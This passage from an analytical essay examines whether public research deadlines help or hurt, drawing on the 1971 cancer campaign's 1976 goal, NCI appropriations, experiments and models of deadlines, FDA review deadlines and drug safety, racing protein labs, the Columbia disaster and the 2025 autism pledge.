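Marston's strongest argument applied to both the agency and the deadline. He thought researchers lacked basic knowledge of how living things work, and that better coordination could not make up for that. At a hearing in March 1971, Senator Claiborne Pell asked whether cancer would already have been conquered if the country had spent as much on it over ten years as on reaching the Moon. Marston answered "absolutely no," because scientists relying on what they knew ten years earlier would have put the money into the wrong areas. An early date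 increases this risk, because sponsors have to choose projects before anyone knows which ones matter.

The panel's own scientific report gives some support to Marston. It lists 103 promising areas across seven fields and repeatedly notes gaps in basic knowledge. Rettig concludes that medical scientists on the panel could not show that any major advance was imminent. With so many leads and no way to tell which would succeed, they had no basis for a schedule ending in 1976. TIME warned in 1971 that talk of a cure might raise false hopes before researchers had done the groundwork.

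### How much money Congress provided

The table gives the institute's appropriations from 1970 to 1980. The figures for the first three years come from NIH, and the rest from the National Cancer Institute's *Appropriations of the NCI 1973-2000*. The constant-dollar column gives each amount in 1970 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. These values are approximate because the index covers calendar years and the appropriations cover fiscal years.

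| Fiscal year | Current dollars (millions) | Increase over previous year | Constant 1970 dollars (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1970 | 181 | — | 181 |
| 1971 | 233 | 28% | 223 |
| 1972 | 379 | 62% | 352 |
| 1973 | 492 | 30% | 430 |
| 1974 | 551 | 12% | 434 |
| 1975 | 692 | 25% | 499 |
| 1976 | 762 | 10% | 519 |
| 1977 | 815 | 7% | 522 |
| 1978 | 872 | 7% | 519 |
| 1979 | 937 | 7% | 501 |
| 1980 | 1,000 | 7% | 471 |

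For 1974, NIH gives $527 million instead of $551 million. The 1976 figure leaves out $153 million for an extra three-month budget period between fiscal 1976 and fiscal 1977.

The National Cancer Institute's buying power nearly tripled between 1970 and 1976, and in 1980 it was still about 2.6 times the 1970 level. The National Library of Medicine says that spending under the National Cancer Act barely kept up with inflation during the 1970s, but that describes the years from 1976 to 1978 rather than the whole decade.

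Funding for cancer research also grew much faster than funding for other fields. According to NIH figures, the cancer institute's appropriation rose by 191% between 1970 and 1974, while those of nine other institutes rose by 39% in total. General enthusiasm for medical research therefore cannot explain most of the increase. By 1976 the institute was receiving $762 million, close to the panel's lower target of $800 million, though inflation had reduced the value of that money by about a third.

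### What the date contributed

It is much harder to say how much of this money Congress provided because of the date, since the campaign also had famous supporters and skilled lobbyists, and cancer frightened people. McKenzie attributes Congress's interest to promising research on leukemia drugs and cancer viruses, and to controversy over the institute's recent budgets. Congress set aside most of the 1971 increase for virus research. The rivalry between Nixon and Kennedy then gave both parties a reason to support a larger program before the 1972 election.

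Lasker's earlier success is also a reason to doubt the date's effect, since appropriations had grown enormously before she proposed 1976. But her old methods had stopped working by the late 1960s, so the date may have helped revive her campaign. The date gave Rooney a patriotic resolution that nobody wanted to oppose. It probably mattered less by January 1971, when Nixon asked for $100 million without promising a cure by any particular year.

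The money had clearer effects, all of which the institute could have achieved without a 1976 deadline. According to *Funding impact of the National Cancer Act and beyond*, the institute's spending on grants rose from $93 million in fiscal 1970 to more than $416 million in 1978. The Act also provided for at least 15 new cancer centers, modeled on three existing ones, to combine research with teaching and patient care. Another program spread research findings to doctors and hospitals, awarding more than 100 grants and contracts in its first full year.

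Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon who served on the panel, notes in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that much of the period's progress against leukemia and Hodgkin's disease came just before the Act. Those successes helped to inspire the campaign.

Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, credited prevention for much of the later fall in cancer deaths. He told Retro Report that the National Cancer Act may have contributed less than the surgeon general's 1964 announcement that smoking causes lung cancer. Deaths avoided because people quit smoking are not evidence that a deadline for finding a cure worked.

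### The backlash

Public criticism began before the deadline. In May 1975, CBS News reported that the American Cancer Society was answering charges that the program was wasteful and ineffective. That August, an NBC reporter said there was "little tangible to show" for the money. Cancer death rates kept rising after 1976. People called the effort "a medical Vietnam," the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler told KFF Health News.

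Frank Rauscher, the institute's director, had published a much more cheerful account in January 1975, which appears with a later commentary by Brawley in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*. Rauscher wrote about progress toward the "ultimate conquest" of cancer and described the work as an effort to reduce illness and death. Reducing illness and death was a different and more realistic aim than finding a cure by 1976.

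Rauscher was especially proud of a program to screen as many as 270,000 women a year for breast cancer. The program had found cancer in roughly 300 women without symptoms, and in about 75% of them the disease had not reached the lymph nodes, compared with the usual 45%. He also reported that the drug L-PAM made breast cancer less likely to return after surgery. Among premenopausal women, the cancer came back in 1 of 30 who took the drug and in 11 of 37 who took a placebo.

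Brawley objects that Rauscher often relied on substitutes for the result that mattered, fewer deaths. Early detection and five-year survival can both improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer in 1980 whatever her doctors do. If she is diagnosed after noticing a lump in 1976, she survives four years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer in 1974, she survives six and counts as a five-year survivor, although she dies on the same day.

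Rauscher had some better evidence from a study of 31,000 women, in which screening had reduced breast cancer deaths by a third over five years. Brawley accepts that mammography had shown promise but thinks the institute introduced it too quickly, before radiologists and pathologists had enough training. Two years after Rauscher's report, a pathologist reviewed 506 very small growths that the program had classed as cancer and found that 66 were neither invasive cancer nor its early form, ductal carcinoma in situ. Almost all of the women with these 66 growths had already had treatment, usually a radical mastectomy. Brawley blames haste for these mistakes, but he does not show that the 1976 date caused the haste.

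### Whether the backlash cost money

The institute's appropriation never fell during the 1970s, but its growth slowed sharply. It rose 25% in 1975, 10% in 1976 and about 7% in each of the next four years. Inflation rose above 7%, so the institute's buying power fell by about 10% between 1977 and 1980.

The slowdown may have had causes other than the criticism, though the timing fits. The panel had planned rapid expansion only until 1976, and by then the institute's budget was close to the planned level. After that, inflation hurt the budget most. Legislators gave the institute steady annual increases, which they probably would not have done if they had wanted to punish it, though some may have used the criticism as a reason not to offer more.

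Cancer research also kept much of its funding gain over other fields. The institute received about 13% of NIH's appropriations in 1970, and DeVita recalled a share of about 25% at one point in the 1980s. These two figures don't show whether the share had fallen from a peak in the mid-1970s, and such a fall would be the clearest sign of a backlash.

The damage to reputations is easier to establish. Arthur Upton, who directed the institute from 1977 to 1979, recalled that people often asked him why the war on cancer had not progressed as quickly as the atomic bomb or Apollo. The National Library of Medicine says that Lasker lost political influence by suggesting that the country could conquer cancer within a few years, and that the disappointment contributed to public skepticism about medical research.

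### The case that the Act paid off later

Defenders of the Act argue that critics in the 1970s expected results too soon. Much of the money went into molecular biology, the study of how genes and other molecules control cells. DeVita says that in the 1980s the institute had about a quarter of NIH's budget and supported half of all molecular biology research in the United States. Ned Sharpless, who directed the institute at the Act's 50th anniversary, told KFF Health News that this research was advancing even when patients' outcomes seemed to change little.

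Memorial Sloan Kettering links this work to later treatments. Within ten years of the Act, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop discovered that normal human cells contain genes that can cause cancer. Such findings helped researchers develop drugs aimed at the faults that make tumors grow. Craig Thompson, the center's president at the Act's 50th anniversary, says that immunotherapy, which uses the immune system against cancer, also depended on tools that scientists developed with money from the Act. By then, about a third of cancer patients were receiving some form of immunotherapy.

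Most of the people making this argument had run the program or led centers it funded, so they had reasons to see it favorably. Some of the research would have happened without the Act. Rauscher himself says the institute's work on cancer viruses, which led to the discovery of cancer-causing genes, began in the mid-1960s. Still, a budget that nearly tripled in real terms must have allowed more of this research.

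The argument justifies the money much better than the date. Schmidt recalled in 1995 that he had thought doctors needed basic research before they could hope to cure diseases like cancer, although outsiders assumed that his panel wanted to rush into treatments. According to Rhoads, the institute's directors and advisers put most of the new money into understanding how cancer cells grow and spread, and limited the share for applied research. If they had tried to meet the 1976 deadline, they would have had little reason to fund work that took decades to reach patients.

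## What deadlines do to researchers' effort

Even a deadline that raises no money may be worth setting if it makes researchers work harder or better. People do slow down when they have time to spare. In an experiment from *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (1999), undergraduates expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Those who learned before starting the third set that there would be no fourth spent longer on the third than students who still had another to do, and the result held in three follow-up studies. Similarly, students given half as long for Buehler and colleagues' computer assignment finished it in about half the time.

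### Experiments on deadlines

It is less clear that deadlines improve the work itself. The best-known evidence comes from a 2002 experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. They gave people three weeks to find spelling and grammar mistakes in three texts of computer-generated nonsense, paying 10 cents for each mistake found and deducting a dollar for each day a text was late. Some people had evenly spaced deadlines, some chose their own, and the rest only had to submit everything by the end. Many who chose their own set early deadlines, which helped somewhat, but people with evenly spaced deadlines did best.

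Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 people and twice the pay. The groups did not differ reliably in mistakes found, days late or money earned. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier had given the same result. The original instructions no longer existed, so they had to reconstruct the task, which they also moved online. They also noticed that many of the original participants should have lost money under the published pay rule, though Ariely recalled no such problem.

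Many people dropped out of the replication, and even those with evenly spaced deadlines submitted only 52% of their texts. The experiment is still good evidence against an effect as large as Ariely and Wertenbroch reported, but it could have missed a small one.

Deadlines may even reduce the amount of work people finish. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2010), participants earned $95 if they spent 75 hours studying in a particular place over five weeks. Hyndman and Bisin report that more than 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to complete roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Weekly targets make it harder to catch up after a bad week, which may explain the difference. In an experiment of their own, Hyndman and Bisin found that people with strict deadlines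 put off the work, misjudged how hard it was and ran out of time.

Together, these experiments suggest that deadlines affect when people work more than how well they work. Finishing earlier is still valuable if the result is a treatment, but the participants all had tasks they already knew how to do.

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham showed that people usually perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best, provided they are committed to the goal and able to reach it. They also found that when a task is complex and people must first discover a workable method, as in the extreme case of curing a disease, they may do better with a goal of learning how to do the task than with a target for the result.

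### Waiting for a colleague to succeed

Most research missions depend on teams, whose members may each hope that somebody else will solve the problem. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) analyzes a team whose members cannot see how hard the others are working and do not know whether the project will succeed. In their analysis, members work less than they should and put off the work they do. Effort declines over time, and larger teams take longer to succeed.

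A simplified version shows why. Let *v* be the value of a solution to each member, *c* the personal cost of a month's work, and λ the chance that this work produces the solution. Let *W* be what a member can expect to gain by waiting, since the team may still succeed later. A month's work is worthwhile only if:

λ(*v* − *W*) > *c*

Suppose a solution is worth $100,000 to each member, and a month's work costs $6,000 and has a 10% chance of success. If waiting for others to find the solution is worth $50,000, working brings an expected gain of $5,000, which is less than it costs, so the member waits. If a close deadline reduces the value of waiting to $20,000, the expected gain rises to $8,000 and the member works.

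A deadline draws extra effort only if the team believes that the project will really end on that date. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, point out that such a deadline ends the project earlier than would be best for society. A funder who wants the extra effort must be prepared to abandon some projects that are still worth pursuing.

A close deadline can also make people secretive. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies two partners who can each hide a success. When the deadline is far away, they put in little effort but announce any success at once. When it is near, they work hard until they succeed, then keep quiet so that the other partner continues working. The project then lasts until the deadline even if both have succeeded. A funder can reduce this delay by choosing the right deadline, but a deadline that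 is too early or too late makes the partners worse off.

### When only the researchers can see progress

Funders often have to take researchers' word for how a project is going. Green and Taylor consider a researcher who can either work on the funded project or divert the money to something else, such as a pet project. They begin with a project that needs one breakthrough, which both the funder and the researcher know will eventually come if the researcher keeps working.

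Let λ be the average number of breakthroughs per year of work, Π the value of success to the funder, *c* the annual cost of the project, and φ the annual benefit to the researcher of diverting the money. The best deadline for the funder is:

T = (1/λ) × ln[(λΠ − *c*)/φ]

Suppose a breakthrough takes two years on average, so λ is 0.5. Success is worth $10 million, the project costs $1 million a year, and diverting the money is worth $500,000 a year to the researcher. The best deadline is then about 4.2 years. The funder also promises a bonus for success, which starts at about $3.1 million and falls to $1 million by the deadline.

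With these numbers, the researcher has an 87.5% chance of finishing on time. In the other 12.5% of cases, the funder shuts down a good project. Allowing more time would save some of these projects, but the funder would have to offer larger bonuses to keep the researcher honest for longer. If diverting the money were worth only $100,000 a year, the best deadline would be about 7.4 years. If researchers gained nothing by diverting money, the funder would do best to set no deadline, because the only purpose of a deadline in this model is to stop researchers from misusing funds.

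A single deadline works less well if the project needs two breakthroughs and only the researcher can tell when the first has happened. Suppose each breakthrough takes two years on average. A researcher who still needs both has about a 9% chance of finishing with a year left, and less than a 3% chance with six months left. Halving the time cuts the chance of success by more than two-thirds but only halves what the researcher can gain by diverting the money. At some point, a researcher who has made no progress will give up and spend the remaining funds on something else.

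If the funder set an earlier deadline for the first breakthrough, a researcher who missed it could lie. Green and Taylor instead propose a soft deadline, when the funder asks for a progress report. A researcher who reports a breakthrough gets a short, fixed period to finish. One who reports no breakthrough goes on probation, during which the funder may cancel the project at random at any moment. If the researcher makes a breakthrough before then, they get the same fixed period to finish.

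Suppose the fixed period is one year. The funder sets the odds of cancellation so that probation would last a year on average if no breakthrough came. A researcher without a breakthrough gains nothing by lying, because a false claim also brings one year of funding. A researcher who has made the breakthrough would rather have a guaranteed year to finish than risk cancellation. Probation keeps the unsuccessful researcher working, because a breakthrough still earns a full year for the last step.

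Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly cancels projects at random, but they see something similar in the vague penalties that American science agencies threaten for late progress reports. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues also study soft deadlines and conclude that even the best-managed projects will sometimes overrun or face cancellation. A funder who can verify the first step can instead split the project in two, but Kim (2025) finds that the funder must still commit to a deadline.

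A promise to conquer cancer by 1976 is much cruder than any of these arrangements because it sets the same date for every researcher, however close they are to a result.

### Room for early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, though he knew he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant ran out. Within four years he had good evidence that the method could work, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the research that followed.

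Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* because most scientists in Capecchi's position might have taken the reviewers' advice. The story also shows why it is hard to use deadlines to stop people from diverting money, since a funder may not be able to tell from outside whether a project is a self-indulgent pet project or the start of a major discovery.

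In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) explains why a short deadline favors a familiar method over a new one. In his model, a researcher works for two periods and can use either method in each. Let *p* be the familiar method's chance of success, *q* the new method's chance on the first try, and *r* its chance on the second try if the first succeeds. The new method looks worse at first but better after a success, so *q* < *p* < *r*.

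Using the familiar method twice produces 2*p* successes on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the familiar one if it fails, produces:

*q* + *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p*

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to work 80% of the time or never, so *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.8. Over two periods, the familiar method produces 1 success on average, and trying the new one first produces 1.02. But anyone who has to show results after one period should choose the familiar method, which has a 50% chance of success against 40%. With more periods, the new method becomes more attractive because the researcher has longer to use what the first attempt revealed.

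Manso concludes that funders who want new approaches should tolerate or even reward early failure, and reward long-term success. Threatening to end a project discourages idleness but also pushes people toward familiar methods. In Ederer and Manso's laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, participants innovated more and performed better when their pay allowed for early failure and rewarded later success than when they received a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay.

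Azoulay and colleagues studied working scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder. The institute typically supports biologists for five years, usually renews their funding at least once, and lets them change direction. Those it drops receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and scientists who produce few results are less likely to win a renewal.

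The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who generally relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists. They estimate that the Howard Hughes program increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Scientists in the program also moved further from their earlier topics.

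They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists were running bigger risks, but the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so we would expect about that large an increase anyway. The change in their topics is better evidence that they explored more.

The comparison does not show how much of this came from the longer horizon. Howard Hughes chooses scientists it expects to do well, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. Howard Hughes also provides generous budgets, expert feedback, freedom and prestige, any of which could lead to more highly cited work. Its scientists still face deadlines. Their first review is lenient, but the second depends much more on performance. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished,"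 Azoulay told MIT News. That supports making deadlines later and more forgiving, but not removing them.

### From grants to public promises

Public missions seldom work like the experiments and models, in which the people who do the work also face the deadline and lose something if they miss it. Ralph Yarborough and John Rooney, who promoted the 1976 cancer goal in Congress, did not do cancer research, and both had left Congress before 1976. A cancer researcher in the 1970s had more reason to worry about the next grant renewal than about the 1976 goal.

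The penalties for missing the goal were also weak. Congress kept raising the National Cancer Institute's appropriation for the rest of the 1970s. In the models, a deadline increases researchers' effort because the funder will stop paying if they miss it. That threat becomes less believable as the goal becomes more important, since few people would want a government to abandon cancer research because a cure was late.

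Weak penalties also limit the harm. A public date that researchers can ignore will not push them toward familiar methods. The date starts to affect their choices when managers use it to shorten grants, set milestones or decide whose project to cut. These steps could also make researchers work faster, so a sponsor cannot easily get the extra effort without making them somewhat more cautious.

A deadline probably has more influence when the people who set it also run the work. The leaders of the Human Genome Project, for example, moved their target up to 2003 and then had to organize the sequencing. OpenAI employed the researchers responsible for meeting its 2027 goal, so it could put more pressure on them than Congress could on university scientists. But it could also disband their team long before the deadline, as it did in 2024.

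What researchers must produce by a deadline matters more than how long they have. Congress set the 1976 goal six years ahead, which is longer than the usual Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointment. But the institute asks scientists seeking renewal for their five most notable papers, which can be about whatever they discovered, so they have far more ways to succeed than someone who must produce a cure.

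### Getting many groups to move together

The strongest argument for public deadlines is that they help separate groups plan around one another. Suppose a trial of a dementia drug needs a blood test from a university, patients from a dozen hospitals and pills from a manufacturer. None of them gains much by being ready a year before the others, so each may wait for signs that the rest are serious. With a shared date, they all know when to hire staff and spend money. Even an arbitrary date can help in this way, just as agreeing on a time for a meeting matters more than which time is chosen.

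A deadline can also end an argument. Campbell and colleagues quote a management textbook that recommends setting a deadline for a group's final decision. When Kennedy promised a Moon landing, NASA had not decided how to get there. In 1962 it chose to send a small landing craft down from a larger ship in lunar orbit, partly because its engineers thought this gave them the best chance of landing before 1970. Without a deadline, supporters of other methods could have kept asking for more studies.

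A single agency can get these benefits from a private schedule. Making the date public helps more when the work depends on companies, charities and universities that do not answer to the same manager, though each still needs to know what to deliver. Hospitals can plan to enroll 1,000 patients by June, and laboratories can agree to share their data by December, but neither can work out from a date for a cure what to have ready by then. Participants must also believe the date, because if most of them privately expect it to slip, each has a reason to be late as well.

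## How deadlines can distort research

A deadline that researchers take seriously can lead them to rush and skip checks, or to pick questions they can answer in time over questions that matter more. When the date arrives, whoever made the promise may announce a result just because one is due. Most of the evidence on rushing comes from drug regulators with deadlines for their reviews and from laboratories racing to publish. Neither is a public research mission, but both let investigators compare hurried work with similar work done under less pressure.

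### Drug reviews

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it took too long. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in exchange for finishing 90% of reviews on time. Reviewers had six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, later cut to 10. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

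In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to prove unsafe. They counted a drug as unsafe if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. By their first count, this happened to 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

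The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% of 226 others, for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Carpenter admitted that the researchers had missed four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had also left out many. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the comparison considerably.

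A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, leaves little doubt that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Under the 12-month limit, a standard drug still under review was most likely to win approval in the twelfth month. Under the 10-month limit, the peak moved to the tenth. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed show no such peaks.

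The follow-up also tracked 337 drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is much less certain. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers short of time cut back on the final stage, when they settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

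FDA researchers disputed this too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and ignored other obvious explanations, and that the link was no longer statistically significant once they dealt with both. In a separate study of 219 drugs, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017) found no connection between the timing of a review and later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. They could not predict these problems from how close to its target date a drug had been approved (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*).

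A study by researchers outside this dispute partly supports each side. Downing and colleagues (2017; abstract reprinted by katheride in *Hot Topics*, a medical college library's blog series) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline. But they were less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, so a short review was not dangerous in itself. The two groups may disagree because Downing's team counted FDA safety announcements, which the FDA's own researchers left out. These announcements made up almost half of the problems Downing's team recorded.

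All these results could have arisen even if deadlines did not make approvals less safe. Reviewers can finish an easy application early, while a drug with worrying side effects may occupy them until the last week, and that drug would cause more trouble later even if nobody had hurried. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after reviews of similar length before 1992, and they report the same pattern. But nobody has assigned deadlines to drugs at random, so the evidence that deadlines made approvals less safe is suggestive, and much weaker than the evidence that they changed the timing of approvals.

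### Deadlines nobody imposed

Drug regulators also hurry before dates that carry no penalty. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 US drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8.5% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

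Approvals surged in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, but not in other countries, and in Asia in the week before Lunar New Year, but not in America or Europe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators try to finish pending work before a break. The FDA counts its output over a budget year that ends in September, so an official quota would not produce a rush in December.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same kinds of disease approved in the same year. The figure for the United States alone is imprecise, and the true difference there could be close to zero. But adverse effects were also more common when regulators had left an unusually large share of the year's approvals until December, as we would expect if haste were the cause.

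They tested several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological targets. Companies did not seem to be timing their riskiest applications for when reviewers were distracted, since drugs submitted on dates that made their reviews due in December had no more adverse effects than others. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but adjusting for US market size made little difference. Some unmeasured difference between the drugs could still explain the result, but it would have to follow the calendar closely.

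These reviewers lost nothing by waiting until January. Most scientists involved in a national research goal also face only weak penalties for missing it, but the December figures suggest that the goal could still influence them, at least if they feel that others are counting their output.

### Races between laboratories

Competition can hurry scientists even without a deadline. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The database also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, which provides a measure of quality that does not depend on anyone's opinion or on the protein's importance.

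Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the database. They used facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Structures ranked near the top by predicted citations were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

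Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins were of lower quality simply because those proteins are harder to work with. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the lower quality, quality should have fallen with importance just as much in these groups, but it fell less. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who were told that a project faced heavy competition also said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

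Part of the gap reflects who works on which protein. Among structures from the same lead scientist, the loss of quality shrinks to about half a standard deviation, which is still substantial, and the difference in speed is small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the loss was temporary, because other teams later deposited better versions. But improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on the assumptions.

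A race is probably worse than a public deadline, because a scientist who fears a rival has to assume the rival could publish tomorrow, whereas a laboratory with a six-year goal knows it has six years. A distant public deadline should therefore cause less rushing at first and more as it gets close.

### The space station date and the *Columbia* accident

The drug and protein studies compare finished products, so they can't show how deadlines affected people's decisions. Investigators traced those effects after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Foam insulation broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

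The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave much of its attention to the date NASA had set for launching Node 2, February 19, 2004, about a year after the accident. Node 2 was the module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The date came from a 2001 cost-cutting plan, and the Board considered it realistic when it was set. Managers assumed they could postpone the launch if they had to.

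That became harder as the date became a test of NASA's competence. The White House and Congress had put the agency "on probation," according to the Board's report (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). NASA had to show it could keep to a schedule and budget or risk losing the rest of the station. The Board wrote that managers "brushed aside" suggestions that the date would be hard to meet. Headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to it.

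Meanwhile the schedule ran out of spare time. Technical problems grounded the shuttles in the summer of 2002. In September managers postponed several station flights but kept the February 19 deadline, which left four launches to fit into five months. By December they were planning to work through holidays and add a third shift, and they had skipped or deferred some tests they used to require. Even with these measures, they expected Node 2 to be a month or two late.

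In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster rocket on another shuttle flight. NASA had formally classed earlier losses of foam from that spot as anomalies. This time managers instead ordered a study due after the next launch, then approved that launch on the grounds that the foam did not endanger it. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing *Columbia*'s last mission, called this reasoning "lousy" while *Columbia* was in orbit. She had attended the meeting where managers accepted it and had not challenged it.

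The Board had good evidence of schedule pressure but had to infer its effect on the foam decision. Managers had another reason to launch on time, since a crew on the station was nearing a 180-day limit on its stay. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, before anyone had chosen the 2004 date. Asking the people involved did not settle the matter, because every manager denied there had been schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it, according to Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the Board (Cowing, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, 2003). When a reporter asked NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, whether he felt accountable after mentioning the date so often, he said "Absolutely" (SpaceRef, *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia*, 2003). But he added that he felt accountable for everything at the agency, so he conceded little about the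 date.

What I would call the main error here was refusing to move a reasonable date after conditions had changed.

 NASA's planners could count the days of slack before each flight, so they could see the trouble coming.

### Questions that fit the schedule

A deadline can also change which questions researchers ask. Suppose a cancer program has six years. A trial that needs two years to recruit patients and five more to see who survives cannot report in time, but a trial that measures whether tumors shrink within six months can. A manager who has to show results by the deadline will prefer the second trial, even though a drug can shrink tumors without helping anyone live longer.

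This is harder to study than rushing, because a question that nobody pursued leaves little trace. Drug regulation shows why the temptation exists. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is visible at once, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators in a hurry approve drugs instead of rejecting them because people count approvals but can't count the injuries that a rejection prevented.

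Narrowing the question is sometimes sensible. A five-year program should not spend all its money on ten-year trials, and a quick trial can show which drugs are worth testing in a longer one. Narrowing does harm when the sponsor presents the answer to the narrower question as the one it promised, or when the plan leaves out the people with the hardest problems. Some patients with advanced disease complained that a later cancer deadline left them out in this way.

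### The autism pledge

On April 10, 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a cabinet meeting that by September "we will know what has caused the autism epidemic." He said the government would then be able to eliminate the exposures responsible for it. He was assuming an environmental cause, although genes strongly influence autism and many researchers attribute much of the rise in diagnoses to broader definitions and better detection.

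Five months is too short for most new research on the question. Scientists who wanted to track exposures during pregnancy would have to wait for the babies to be born and then, in most cases, several more years for a diagnosis. They could meet the deadline only by reanalyzing existing data.

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, which had to organize the research, soon gave a different timeline. He hoped scientists would start work around September, but he would not guarantee when they would have answers. Kennedy himself later told CNN that he would have some information by September but that the most solid answers would probably take another six months.

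The administration made its announcement on September 22 anyway. President Donald Trump told pregnant women to avoid acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol, and the FDA said it would add a warning about autism to the label. Officials also promoted leucovorin, a form of folate, as a treatment for some children with autism symptoms. NIH named 13 research projects that would share about $50 million.

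In its letter to doctors that day, the FDA was much more cautious than the president and acknowledged that nobody had established that acetaminophen causes autism. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists continued to recommend the drug when pregnant women need it, partly because an untreated fever can be harmful.

Some studies found a link between acetaminophen and autism, but women who take a painkiller may differ in their genes or illnesses from those who don't. In 2024, Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues addressed this using records of about 2.5 million Swedish children. Overall, children exposed before birth were slightly more likely to be diagnosed with autism. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings, who share parents and much of their upbringing.

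A regulator can reasonably warn people about a possible risk before anyone has proved it, but such a warning would not fulfill a promise to know the cause. NIH had only just chosen its 13 projects, so their results could not have informed the announcement. We can't tell whether officials would have said less without a deadline, since some may have found the older studies convincing. But the deadline clearly helped determine when they spoke.

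### The cost of having no date

These distortions don't show that research goes better without deadlines. Before Congress gave the FDA deadlines, patients waited for drugs that the agency eventually judged safe and effective. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug saves 600 lives a year, getting it to patients 14 months sooner saves 700 lives. Some of the improvement must have come from the extra reviewers that the fees paid for, but the deadlines were part of the same agreement.

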